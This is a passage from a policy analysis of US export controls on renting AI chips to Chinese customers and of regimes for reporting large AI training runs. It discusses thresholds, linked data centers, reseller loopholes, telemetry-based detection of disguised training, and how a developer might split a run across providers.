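Chinese retailers and social media companies can still rent chips for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. They use a lot of computing power, so the exemption probably spares many ordinary businesses from the controls.

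A tenant could cheat by using the same chips to recommend shoes during the day and train a language model at night, since a data center operator who sees only chip-hours may not notice the difference.

### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

BIS defines a "significant" volume as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. When a chip can handle several bit lengths, the rules use the one that gives the highest TPP.

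An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The current GB300 system gets its highest result with 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis lists 15,000 trillion operations per second for each of its chips:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

Those 200 chips fit into three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At 2 kilowatts each, they need about 0.4 megawatts, or 0.04 percent of the IT power at New Carlisle. Public databases of large data centers would never record a customer of that size.

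The threshold is also far below what a frontier developer uses. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the revoked 2023 order required developers to report a training run. BIS therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's proposed scheme for compute providers would check, but only if they are Chinese or from another listed country.

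TPP measures speed, while Egan and Heim would count total FLOP. A customer renting 700 H100s has about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of peak. Renting 800 H100s for four hours would put a customer over the threshold, even though it would perform only about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth as much. Speed is easier to check, because a supplier can count the chips in a contract before the customer uses them, but it is a poor measure of how much computing a customer can do over time.

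#### Linked data centers

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 400 H100s in each of two buildings. But BIS adds together the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Each building has only 6.3 million TPP, but if the two are linked, the customer has 12.7 million and the supplier needs a license.

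A big cloud company may have trouble deciding which of its buildings are linked, since connecting them is much of what it sells. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, suggests that such companies consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. It also names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise with BIS.

It is also unclear whose computing power counts. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If five unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s in the same building, none comes near the threshold alone, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator will probably use the total.

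These cases show where the new section applies. In each one, the supplier knows who the customer is.

| Customer and chips | License needed under § 744.24? |
|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes |
| The same subsidiary, 500 H100s in Malaysia | No, unless linked sites bring the total above the threshold |
| Chinese online retailer, 1,000 H100s in Thailand for product recommendations | No |
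| Shanghai office of a French carmaker, 1,000 H100s in Japan | No |
| Singapore start-up with Chinese founders but no Chinese parent company, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | No, if its headquarters is really in Singapore |
| Chinese AI developer, 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Probably not |

### Licenses for five countries

A control that depends on what a supplier knows does little when the supplier is unaware of the problem, so BIS added one that applies regardless. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert chips sent there, and the commerce secretary can add other countries.

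The license requirement does not apply to chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as somebody reports the shipments, which Stan says happens monthly. A US cloud company can therefore keep filling a data center in Malaysia without applying for a license each time, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The remote-access control still applies to the US company, so it needs a license, like anyone else, to rent 1,000 of those H100s to a Chinese developer.

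This part of the rule could give US officials information that nobody has published. Epoch AI, for example, lists no chip owner for DayOne Nusajaya, a 473-megawatt site in Malaysia, and nothing in its entry suggests that the site has Chinese users. A site that size could hold more than 1,000 times the threshold in current chips, and a non-American company will now have to identify itself to BIS before importing more of them.

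### Services that were already running

Data centers that were renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. A separate provision gives suppliers about a month to complete certain shipments that were already on their way. AIAIAI.FYI reports that this period ends on December 21.

BIS warns that an operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is an unusual threat to make instead of simply stating that the operator will have broken the law. Losing access to the next generation of chips could be worse than a fine for a neocloud that has to buy new ones every few years, but it may do little to deter an owner that plans to run its old machines until they fail.

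BIS may have chosen the wording because of its own earlier opinions. A company that read them in 2025 had good reason to think that renting chips to a Chinese customer was legal. Morrison Foerster nevertheless warns that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past arrangements. Operators may therefore hesitate to apply, since applying for a license to continue a service means admitting that the service exists.

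### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to anything covered by the export rules. BIS could require a license for remote use of a chip in Virginia or Malaysia without having to find an export, reexport or transfer.

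The bill would give BIS the authority to restrict chip rentals but would not itself prohibit any. BIS would then have to write rules on which chips, customers and amounts to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that implementing the bill would require more "know your customer" checks. That seems right, since a cloud company can't apply for a license for a foreign user without knowing that the user is foreign.

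#### What counts as remote access?

Representative Mike Lawler of New York offered the *Remote Access Security Act* as an amendment to a larger bill in June 2026. The amendment defined remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to a controlled item in another location. The definition included access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" (Lawler, 2026).

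The word "negligent" would go further than the November rule, because a company that failed to make reasonable checks could be negligent without being aware of a high probability that its customer was Chinese. It is also unclear whose negligence counts. Grammatically, the phrase describes the foreign person's access, but it makes little sense to speak of a customer negligently renting 1,000 chips. The drafters more likely meant the cloud company's negligence, but BIS or a court would have to settle the point.

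"Foreign person" is broad too, and would cover a British hospital as well as a Chinese AI developer. Lawler's text limits this by counting access only if the commerce secretary makes a determination about how the item would be used. Whether the controls covered ordinary cloud customers would therefore depend on the secretary's judgment and BIS's rules rather than on the definition.

In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum says the bill would probably make it harder for foreign adversaries to develop military equipment and AI. It also expects the bill to limit innovation in the United States, and asks lawmakers to weigh the two effects. How much the bill limited innovation would depend on how BIS used its authority. A threshold as high as the one in the November rule would not affect most foreign cloud customers, whereas a rule that covered single chips would affect many of them.

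The bill still needs to pass the Senate and get the president's signature to become law. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues counted the bill among the legislation "on the way".

The November rule makes the bill less urgent but not redundant. US data centers remain the largest gap. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis if a company challenged the rule in court, because BIS held for years that renting out computing power was outside its authority. In the meantime, a challenger could point to the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs new powers. BIS's best answer is that it has always been able to attach conditions to chip exports.

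### Who has to find out, and who checks?

BIS leaves most of the investigation to companies. A chip maker or server company has to ask where its products are going and whom the data center serves. The data center operator has to ask who its customers are and who owns them. Neither has to send BIS a list of everyone it has checked unless it applies for a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers exports of certain chips to China, already required license applicants to list remote users by location and ultimate parent. A supplier that applies for a license under the November rule will presumably have to answer similar questions, but officials won't get this information from a supplier that decides it doesn't need a license.

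#### When a customer resells

Resale is where this arrangement is weakest. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a Chinese AI developer. BIS covers "indirect" access, so the reseller in the middle doesn't change the answer. What matters is what the operator knows:

- If the reseller names the developer, the operator needs a license.
- If the reseller refuses to name its customers, the operator takes a risk by continuing, because officials may conclude that it chose not to find out.
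- If the reseller names a false customer and the papers look convincing, the operator probably has a defense.

The dishonest reseller's liability is less certain. BIS makes the data center's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer" responsible for getting a license for a change of use. The reseller caused the change but never had the chips, so it could argue that it transferred nothing. Officials might do better to pursue it for causing someone else's violation or for making false statements.

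A Singapore reseller may also be out of reach in practice. BIS's strongest measure against foreign companies is to stop US suppliers from dealing with them. This works on a neocloud that needs Nvidia's next chip but not on a shell company set up for one contract, which is probably why BIS also threatens the countries that host the data centers. If a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, demand licenses for more chips or lower its standing in the export control system. Such a threat gives Malaysia's regulators, who can inspect a Malaysian company's books, a reason to do so.

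Nvidia has reportedly demanded neoclouds' customer lists, and it may be better at checking customers than either government because it can refuse an order without having to prove anything. But Nvidia loses revenue when it refuses, and Megaspeed, the company under suspicion, was one of its own buyers.

### Objections to the rule

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect before anyone could comment on it. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to ask for changes. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. A likely defense is that months of warning would have let buyers rush chips into Southeast Asia before the rule applied.

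In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also ordered it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan's outlet that they had not seen this happen before. The concern is that BIS will have to explain terms such as "linked data centers" and decide applications under a text it did not draft.

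A deeper objection is that the United States now risks losing the advantage Egan and Heim saw in renting, where a provider can cut off a customer's access, whereas a chip cannot be recalled once it is sold. If Chinese developers move their work to chips inside China, US companies will not see how much computing they use and US officials will not be able to stop that work.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. Its supporters can fairly reply that the power to cut off a customer was of little use when nobody had to know who the customer was. BIS can also use licenses to keep some Chinese customers on foreign clouds, under conditions it chooses. The reply is convincing only if BIS grants such licenses. If it refuses nearly all of them, or takes a year to decide, the rule will work much like the complete ban that Egan and Heim opposed.

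The policy is also hard to reconcile with the US decision to let some advanced chips into China. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that sales of Nvidia's H200 there create ambiguity and give Chinese developers high-end chips they would not otherwise have. A Chinese company may get a license to own H200s in Shanghai while its supplier in Malaysia waits for permission to rent it the same model. Requiring a license for both makes some sense because officials can then review the customer in each case, but a chip in Malaysia is easier to switch off than one in Shanghai.

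### Early effects

About two weeks after the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis published a first count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled because of it, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At the retail price of $5.00 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis lists for a current Nvidia system, that sum would rent about 287,000 chips for a year. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because large customers pay less than retail and the total may include more than rent. Some of the delayed business could return once BIS starts deciding applications.

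Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. It may keep some access, because its suppliers may get licenses and small rentals remain legal without a license. Still, if the sources are right, Moonshot does not think that chips available in China could quickly replace the ones it rents abroad.

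SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models in China and run the finished ones overseas. The BIS rule covers running a model too, so this would not avoid the rule by itself. But a developer can answer users' requests from many small groups of chips, whereas training works best on thousands of closely connected chips, far above the threshold. If a developer rents 150 current chips from each of ten unconnected companies, none of those companies has to apply for a license.

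## Would reporting large training runs show who used which machines?

Export controls give suppliers a reason to ask about Chinese customers, but they don't show the US government where American developers train their models. It could help if developers reported their models or training runs, and if owners of clusters (large groups of connected chips) reported that the clusters exist. But neither report would necessarily show which cluster a run used, because the developer may not have to say where it trained the model and the owner may not have to say who used the chips.

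### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 called for both reports. Under its text in the Federal Register (2023), companies developing powerful general-purpose models, or showing an intent to develop them, had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the finished model, and how they protected it from theft;
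- the results of safety tests.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, this reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined a large cluster as chips in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, that could together perform 10^20 operations per second. It did not require AI developers to name their compute providers or cluster owners to name their customers.

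The two thresholds also left a gap, because a developer could train a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. At 35 percent of its peak speed, a cluster of exactly the reportable size would complete 10^26 operations in 33 days, and one a third as large would take 99 days. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the cluster threshold would miss some machines capable of training frontier models.

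In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reports quarterly. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described this as a duty for leading AI developers and cloud providers. The full proposal, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would require a US company to email BIS if it had begun a covered activity or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its first report, the company would have to confirm each quarter for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

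BIS also dropped the condition that a cluster's chips be in one data center, so an owner could not avoid reporting by spreading connected chips across several buildings. It raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

Under the proposal, BIS would have had to ask about training plans, security and safety tests. It could also have asked about other matters, such as which cloud company a developer used. A landlord that supplied only the building would not have had to report, because it would not possess the cluster.

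The government got some answers before the order ended, through a mandatory survey that BIS sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. President Trump rescinded the order a year later, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. BIS appears never to have finished the reporting rule. Its separate proposal, also unfinished, would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs, which would have linked some runs to a provider.

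### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. A site with 80,000 current chips could perform 10^25 operations in less than two days, so the timing of the notice depends mostly on when the developer can be said to know that the model will reach the threshold.

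Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer give notice when it commits computing resources to the run, typically a few days to two weeks before training starts. By then it should know how many chips it will use, how fast they are and how long the run will take. They recommend including those details in the notice, but their list does not include the name of the cloud company. The act also requires developers to keep technical records of the computing used, the training time and the energy consumed.

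Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to announce a training run or say which data center they used. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act has similar thresholds and is due to take effect in January 2027.

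The federal government has opted for voluntary access to models. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's goals as faster innovation and better security. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to let the government examine advanced models 30 days before release and rules out any licensing requirement. An earlier outline had suggested 90 days. Officials can use this access to test a finished model, but they will not learn from the test where the developer trained it.

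| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Threshold | Must the report name the data center or compute provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, models (rescinded) | Developer, to the federal government | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | No |
| 2023 US order, clusters (rescinded) | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster, to the federal government | 10^20 operations per second | Location yes, customers no |
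| 2024 BIS proposal (apparently never finished) | Developers and cluster owners, to BIS | 10^26 operations; 10^20 per second | Not specified for runs, though BIS could ask |
| EU AI Act | Developer, to the European Commission | 10^25 operations | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | Developer, to the public and the state | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developer, to the public and the state | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
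| 2026 US order | Developer, voluntarily, to the federal government | "Covered frontier models" | No |

Heim and colleagues cite a European directive that requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity to report their installed power, data traffic and energy use. These figures describe the data center but don't show who used its machines.

### Checking a report without reading the customer's data

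A developer required to name its cloud provider could still understate how much computing it used. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider check the figure. As in Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would multiply the chip-hours on the customer's bill by the chips' peak speed and utilization.

Heim and colleagues say that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. Their figure seems too high. An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 60,000 of them would complete about 1.6 × 10^26 operations under those conditions. About 38,000 chips would be enough. A provider that watched only for customers with 60,000 chips could therefore miss a reportable run.

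The provider knows all of these numbers except utilization. If it assumes 100 percent, it gets an upper limit on the computing the customer did. For a closer estimate, it can use counters built into the chips, the traffic between servers, and the power the servers draw. These measurements still give only a total for the customer, which could come from one large training run, ten small ones, or a chatbot service.

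Officials could also compare the hardware estimate with one based on the model. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the common rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, the model processes. But Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, and they would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. A developer that reported half its real total could therefore pass this test, but would have more trouble explaining the provider's bill.

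*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes possible future chips that would sign measurements of their own activity, so that a regulator would have evidence without having to trust the chips' owner.

### How a provider can distinguish training from serving

A company that rents 15,000 chips may be training a model or serving one, which means running a finished model for users. Heim and colleagues list several signs of a large training run:

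- the customer has tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network;
- the chips work at a fairly constant rate;
- data moves between servers in regular patterns as they combine their results;
- little data goes to or from the internet.

Heim and colleagues concluded from six interviews with cloud companies that many already collect this kind of information to improve their services. Under their proposal, providers would also ask customers to declare what they are doing, and follow up when the readings and the declaration disagree. Providers could do this without reading the customer's code or training data, but without reading them they cannot currently check which data the customer used or which model it trained.

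Developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers numerical precision too unreliable for telling training from serving, though people often assume that training needs more precise numbers.

Heim and colleagues also cited software that could classify AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy, but warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high in practice. In such studies, researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware. Real customers are more varied, and some may try to hide what they are doing.

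In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well a provider could detect training that a customer had disguised. They recorded nine readings per second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Some runs trained AI models, some served them, and others did unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency. From these readings, their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

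Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the software to recognize them. One disguise mixed training with up to 20 times as much serving. The software did well even against most kinds of disguise it had not seen before, with an average accuracy of 95.2 percent. But it caught only 43 to 87 percent of new disguises when the person hiding the training could study the software to design them.

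Training is hard to hide because it uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same text. Both require processing the text, but training also updates the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing. A customer can spread the energy use over a longer period or hide it among other work, but either makes the run slower or more expensive.

The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about clusters of thousands. Still, the software detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, because traffic between the chips gave it extra clues.

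False alarms could be a bigger problem. In the tests where the work wasn't disguised, the software mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs and 100 of them were training, the same error rates would give about 99 correct alarms and 300 false ones. The provider could avoid most of the false alarms by checking only its largest customers.

Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify. A model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. Much of this work is the same as serving, so the readings might resemble the diluted training that Rahman and Tajdari used as a disguise. They tested reinforcement learning much less extensively than ordinary supervised training and fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and serving may eventually become too similar to separate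 in this way.

### What the landlord, the cloud company and the developer can see

No company in the chain except the developer can see a whole run if the developer uses several providers:

| Information | Landlord of a powered shell | Cloud company | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | For the building or hall | For each server | Only what the provider shares |
| Chips and hours | No | For each of its customers | For all its providers |
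| Training or serving | A hint from power use at best | Probably, for large jobs | Yes |
| Total computing behind a model | No | Only if the customer used no other provider | Yes |

A landlord could confirm that a building was drawing enough power for a reported run, but not which developer was using the power if several shared the building. The cloud company is better placed to check a report, but it may know only the reseller it rents to and not the developer using the machines.

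The check is also less independent when the cloud company and the developer are the same business, as when Google trains its own models on its own chips. An ownership stake or close partnership creates a similar conflict, since both companies benefit if the model succeeds. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers in these cases. Rahman and Tajdari add that a developer that owns its machines could falsify their readings unless the chips were designed to prevent tampering, which a customer renting chips can't easily do.

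### A run divided between two providers

Suppose a developer called Cedar wants to train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The law in this example requires a report on any run above 10^26 operations, and Cedar wants to avoid the report.

Cedar rents 15,000 current chips from Provider A for 53 days. It then copies the half-trained model to Provider B and rents another 15,000 chips for 53 days, using a different subsidiary. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and utilization is 35 percent. For each rental:

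15,000 chips × 53 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

| Record | Customer | Dates | Estimated computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Cedar Labs | March 1 to April 22 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Provider B | CL Research | April 24 to June 15 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Both, matched by ultimate parent | Cedar Holdings | March 1 to June 15 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Neither provider sees a reportable run. A regulator that received both records could look up who owned the two customers, find that they had the same ultimate parent, and add the totals. The dates would also suggest a single run, since the second rental began two days after the first ended.

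The providers' traffic records could strengthen the case. At 16 bits per parameter, Cedar's model takes up about 2 terabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training would add more. Provider A would have a record of a large outgoing transfer around April 23, and Provider B would have a record of a similar incoming one.

The regulator would then compare the providers' records with what Cedar had reported:

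- If Cedar reported the full run but named only Provider A, half of the computing would be missing from A's records. The regulator would ask where Cedar did the rest.
- If Cedar reported two separate models of 6 × 10^25 operations each, the totals would agree. The regulator would have to find out whether the second model began as a copy of the first, and the transfer would be a good reason to ask.
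- If Cedar reported nothing, the regulator would have only the providers' records to go on.

Seferis and Fist propose automating much of this. Their method adds together a customer's jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. It includes jobs as small as 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold here, because many small jobs can make up a large run. For the same reason, GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* had recommended monitoring customers below the threshold.

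Seferis and Fist's method also checks how fast a customer is computing. They would set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model under it would take at least three or four years. If training takes 10^26 operations and the minimum is three years, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. Cedar computes at twelve times that speed at Provider A, so A could flag it without information from B.

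The drawback is that about 1,200 current chips would be enough to exceed the limit. An honest developer that trained ten separate models using 10^25 operations each could also trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few companies to train at this scale. The method is therefore most useful for choosing which customers to question.

A simpler safeguard would be to count the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed, instead of assuming 35 percent utilization. Each provider would then record about 1.7 × 10^26 operations for Cedar, and both would have to report it. Cedar would need at least four providers to stay below the threshold.

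Splitting a run also becomes harder as models grow. A developer would have to divide a run of 10^27 operations among at least ten providers to keep each part at or below 10^26, and Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can handle frontier training. But two providers are enough for a developer like Cedar, whose model is only slightly above the threshold.

The matching fails if Cedar uses companies that the regulator cannot connect to it, or if Provider B is in a country that does not share its records. Seferis and Fist consider the second problem, which is political, the main obstacle.

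Future training methods could create another gap. Seferis and Fist cite experiments, limited to small models and a few dozen chips, in which separate groups of chips trained a model together with about 500 times less communication than usual. If developers could train frontier models with almost no communication, the providers' traffic records would no longer show that the groups were working together. Rahman (2026), who studied training spread across many small sites, recommends registering clusters as well as regulating models, with thresholds based on speed, memory or both.

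No current law in the earlier table requires Provider A or Provider B to send its records to a regulator for this kind of matching.

### Is total training computation still the right measure?

Cedar could also fall below the threshold without hiding anything, because training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Seferis and Fist use, an equally capable model would need only 4 × 10^25 operations a year later. A fixed threshold would not cover that model but would still cover a less efficient competitor.

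Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds work best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and that regulators should update them regularly. Regular updates would keep the number of reports manageable, but regulators would stop hearing about a dangerous ability once enough developers could reproduce it cheaply.

Deciding which computing counts as training has also become harder. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text, once made up 90 to 99 percent of the total. Developers now use much more computing for reinforcement learning, for generating artificial training data, and for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

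Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 3 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems. A reporting rule that counted only pre-training would record half of the 1.2 × 10^26 total. To the cloud company, the older model's work would look like answering users' requests.

Erben and colleagues would count all computing that directly contributes to updating the model, with specific exceptions. SB 53 likewise includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Regulators would still have to decide whether the computing used to run an older model that writes practice problems contributes "directly". Developers may also begin updating their models continuously, so that a run has no obvious start or end. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to give notice when they commit to a training plan that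 they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

No definition of training covers the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, although using more computing at this stage can make some models more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict such computing. It concludes that cloud platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but that the tools work much less well against capable customers who do not cooperate.

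These problems matter less if the aim is only to learn who used which machines. Provider A can report that Cedar used 15,000 chips for 53 days without deciding whether the work was training. Such reports would connect a customer to a provider, and to a site if the provider included the address. They would also cover much ordinary business, so a government would need a good reason to collect them.

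### Who would see the reports?

BIS promised to keep confidential the reports it proposed to require in 2024. Under the Defense Production Act, which it relied on, the government could publish them only if the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. Investors and local officials would have learned nothing directly from the reports.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep most records themselves and report a customer to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect honest customers, but it might not catch Cedar, because neither provider has a record of a run above the threshold.

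Seferis and Fist propose that providers automatically report large jobs, using code numbers instead of customers' names. A regulator could match records from different providers only if they all used the same number for a company and its subsidiaries. Someone would have to keep the list linking numbers to names, which would be sensitive. A short report with the code number, dates, number of chips and estimated amount of computation would be enough for a first check. If the totals looked suspicious, the regulator could ask for the name and further details.

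Foreign customers may still object, with some reason, to a US cloud company reporting on them to the US government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government used a surveillance law to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that a provider could instead report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the United States.

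The European Commission has the opposite problem, because many of the records it would need to verify a developer's notice are outside Europe, where Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of data centers are located. They suggest encouraging developers to voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records. An honest developer might agree, since the records would support its figures, but Cedar would have good reason to refuse.
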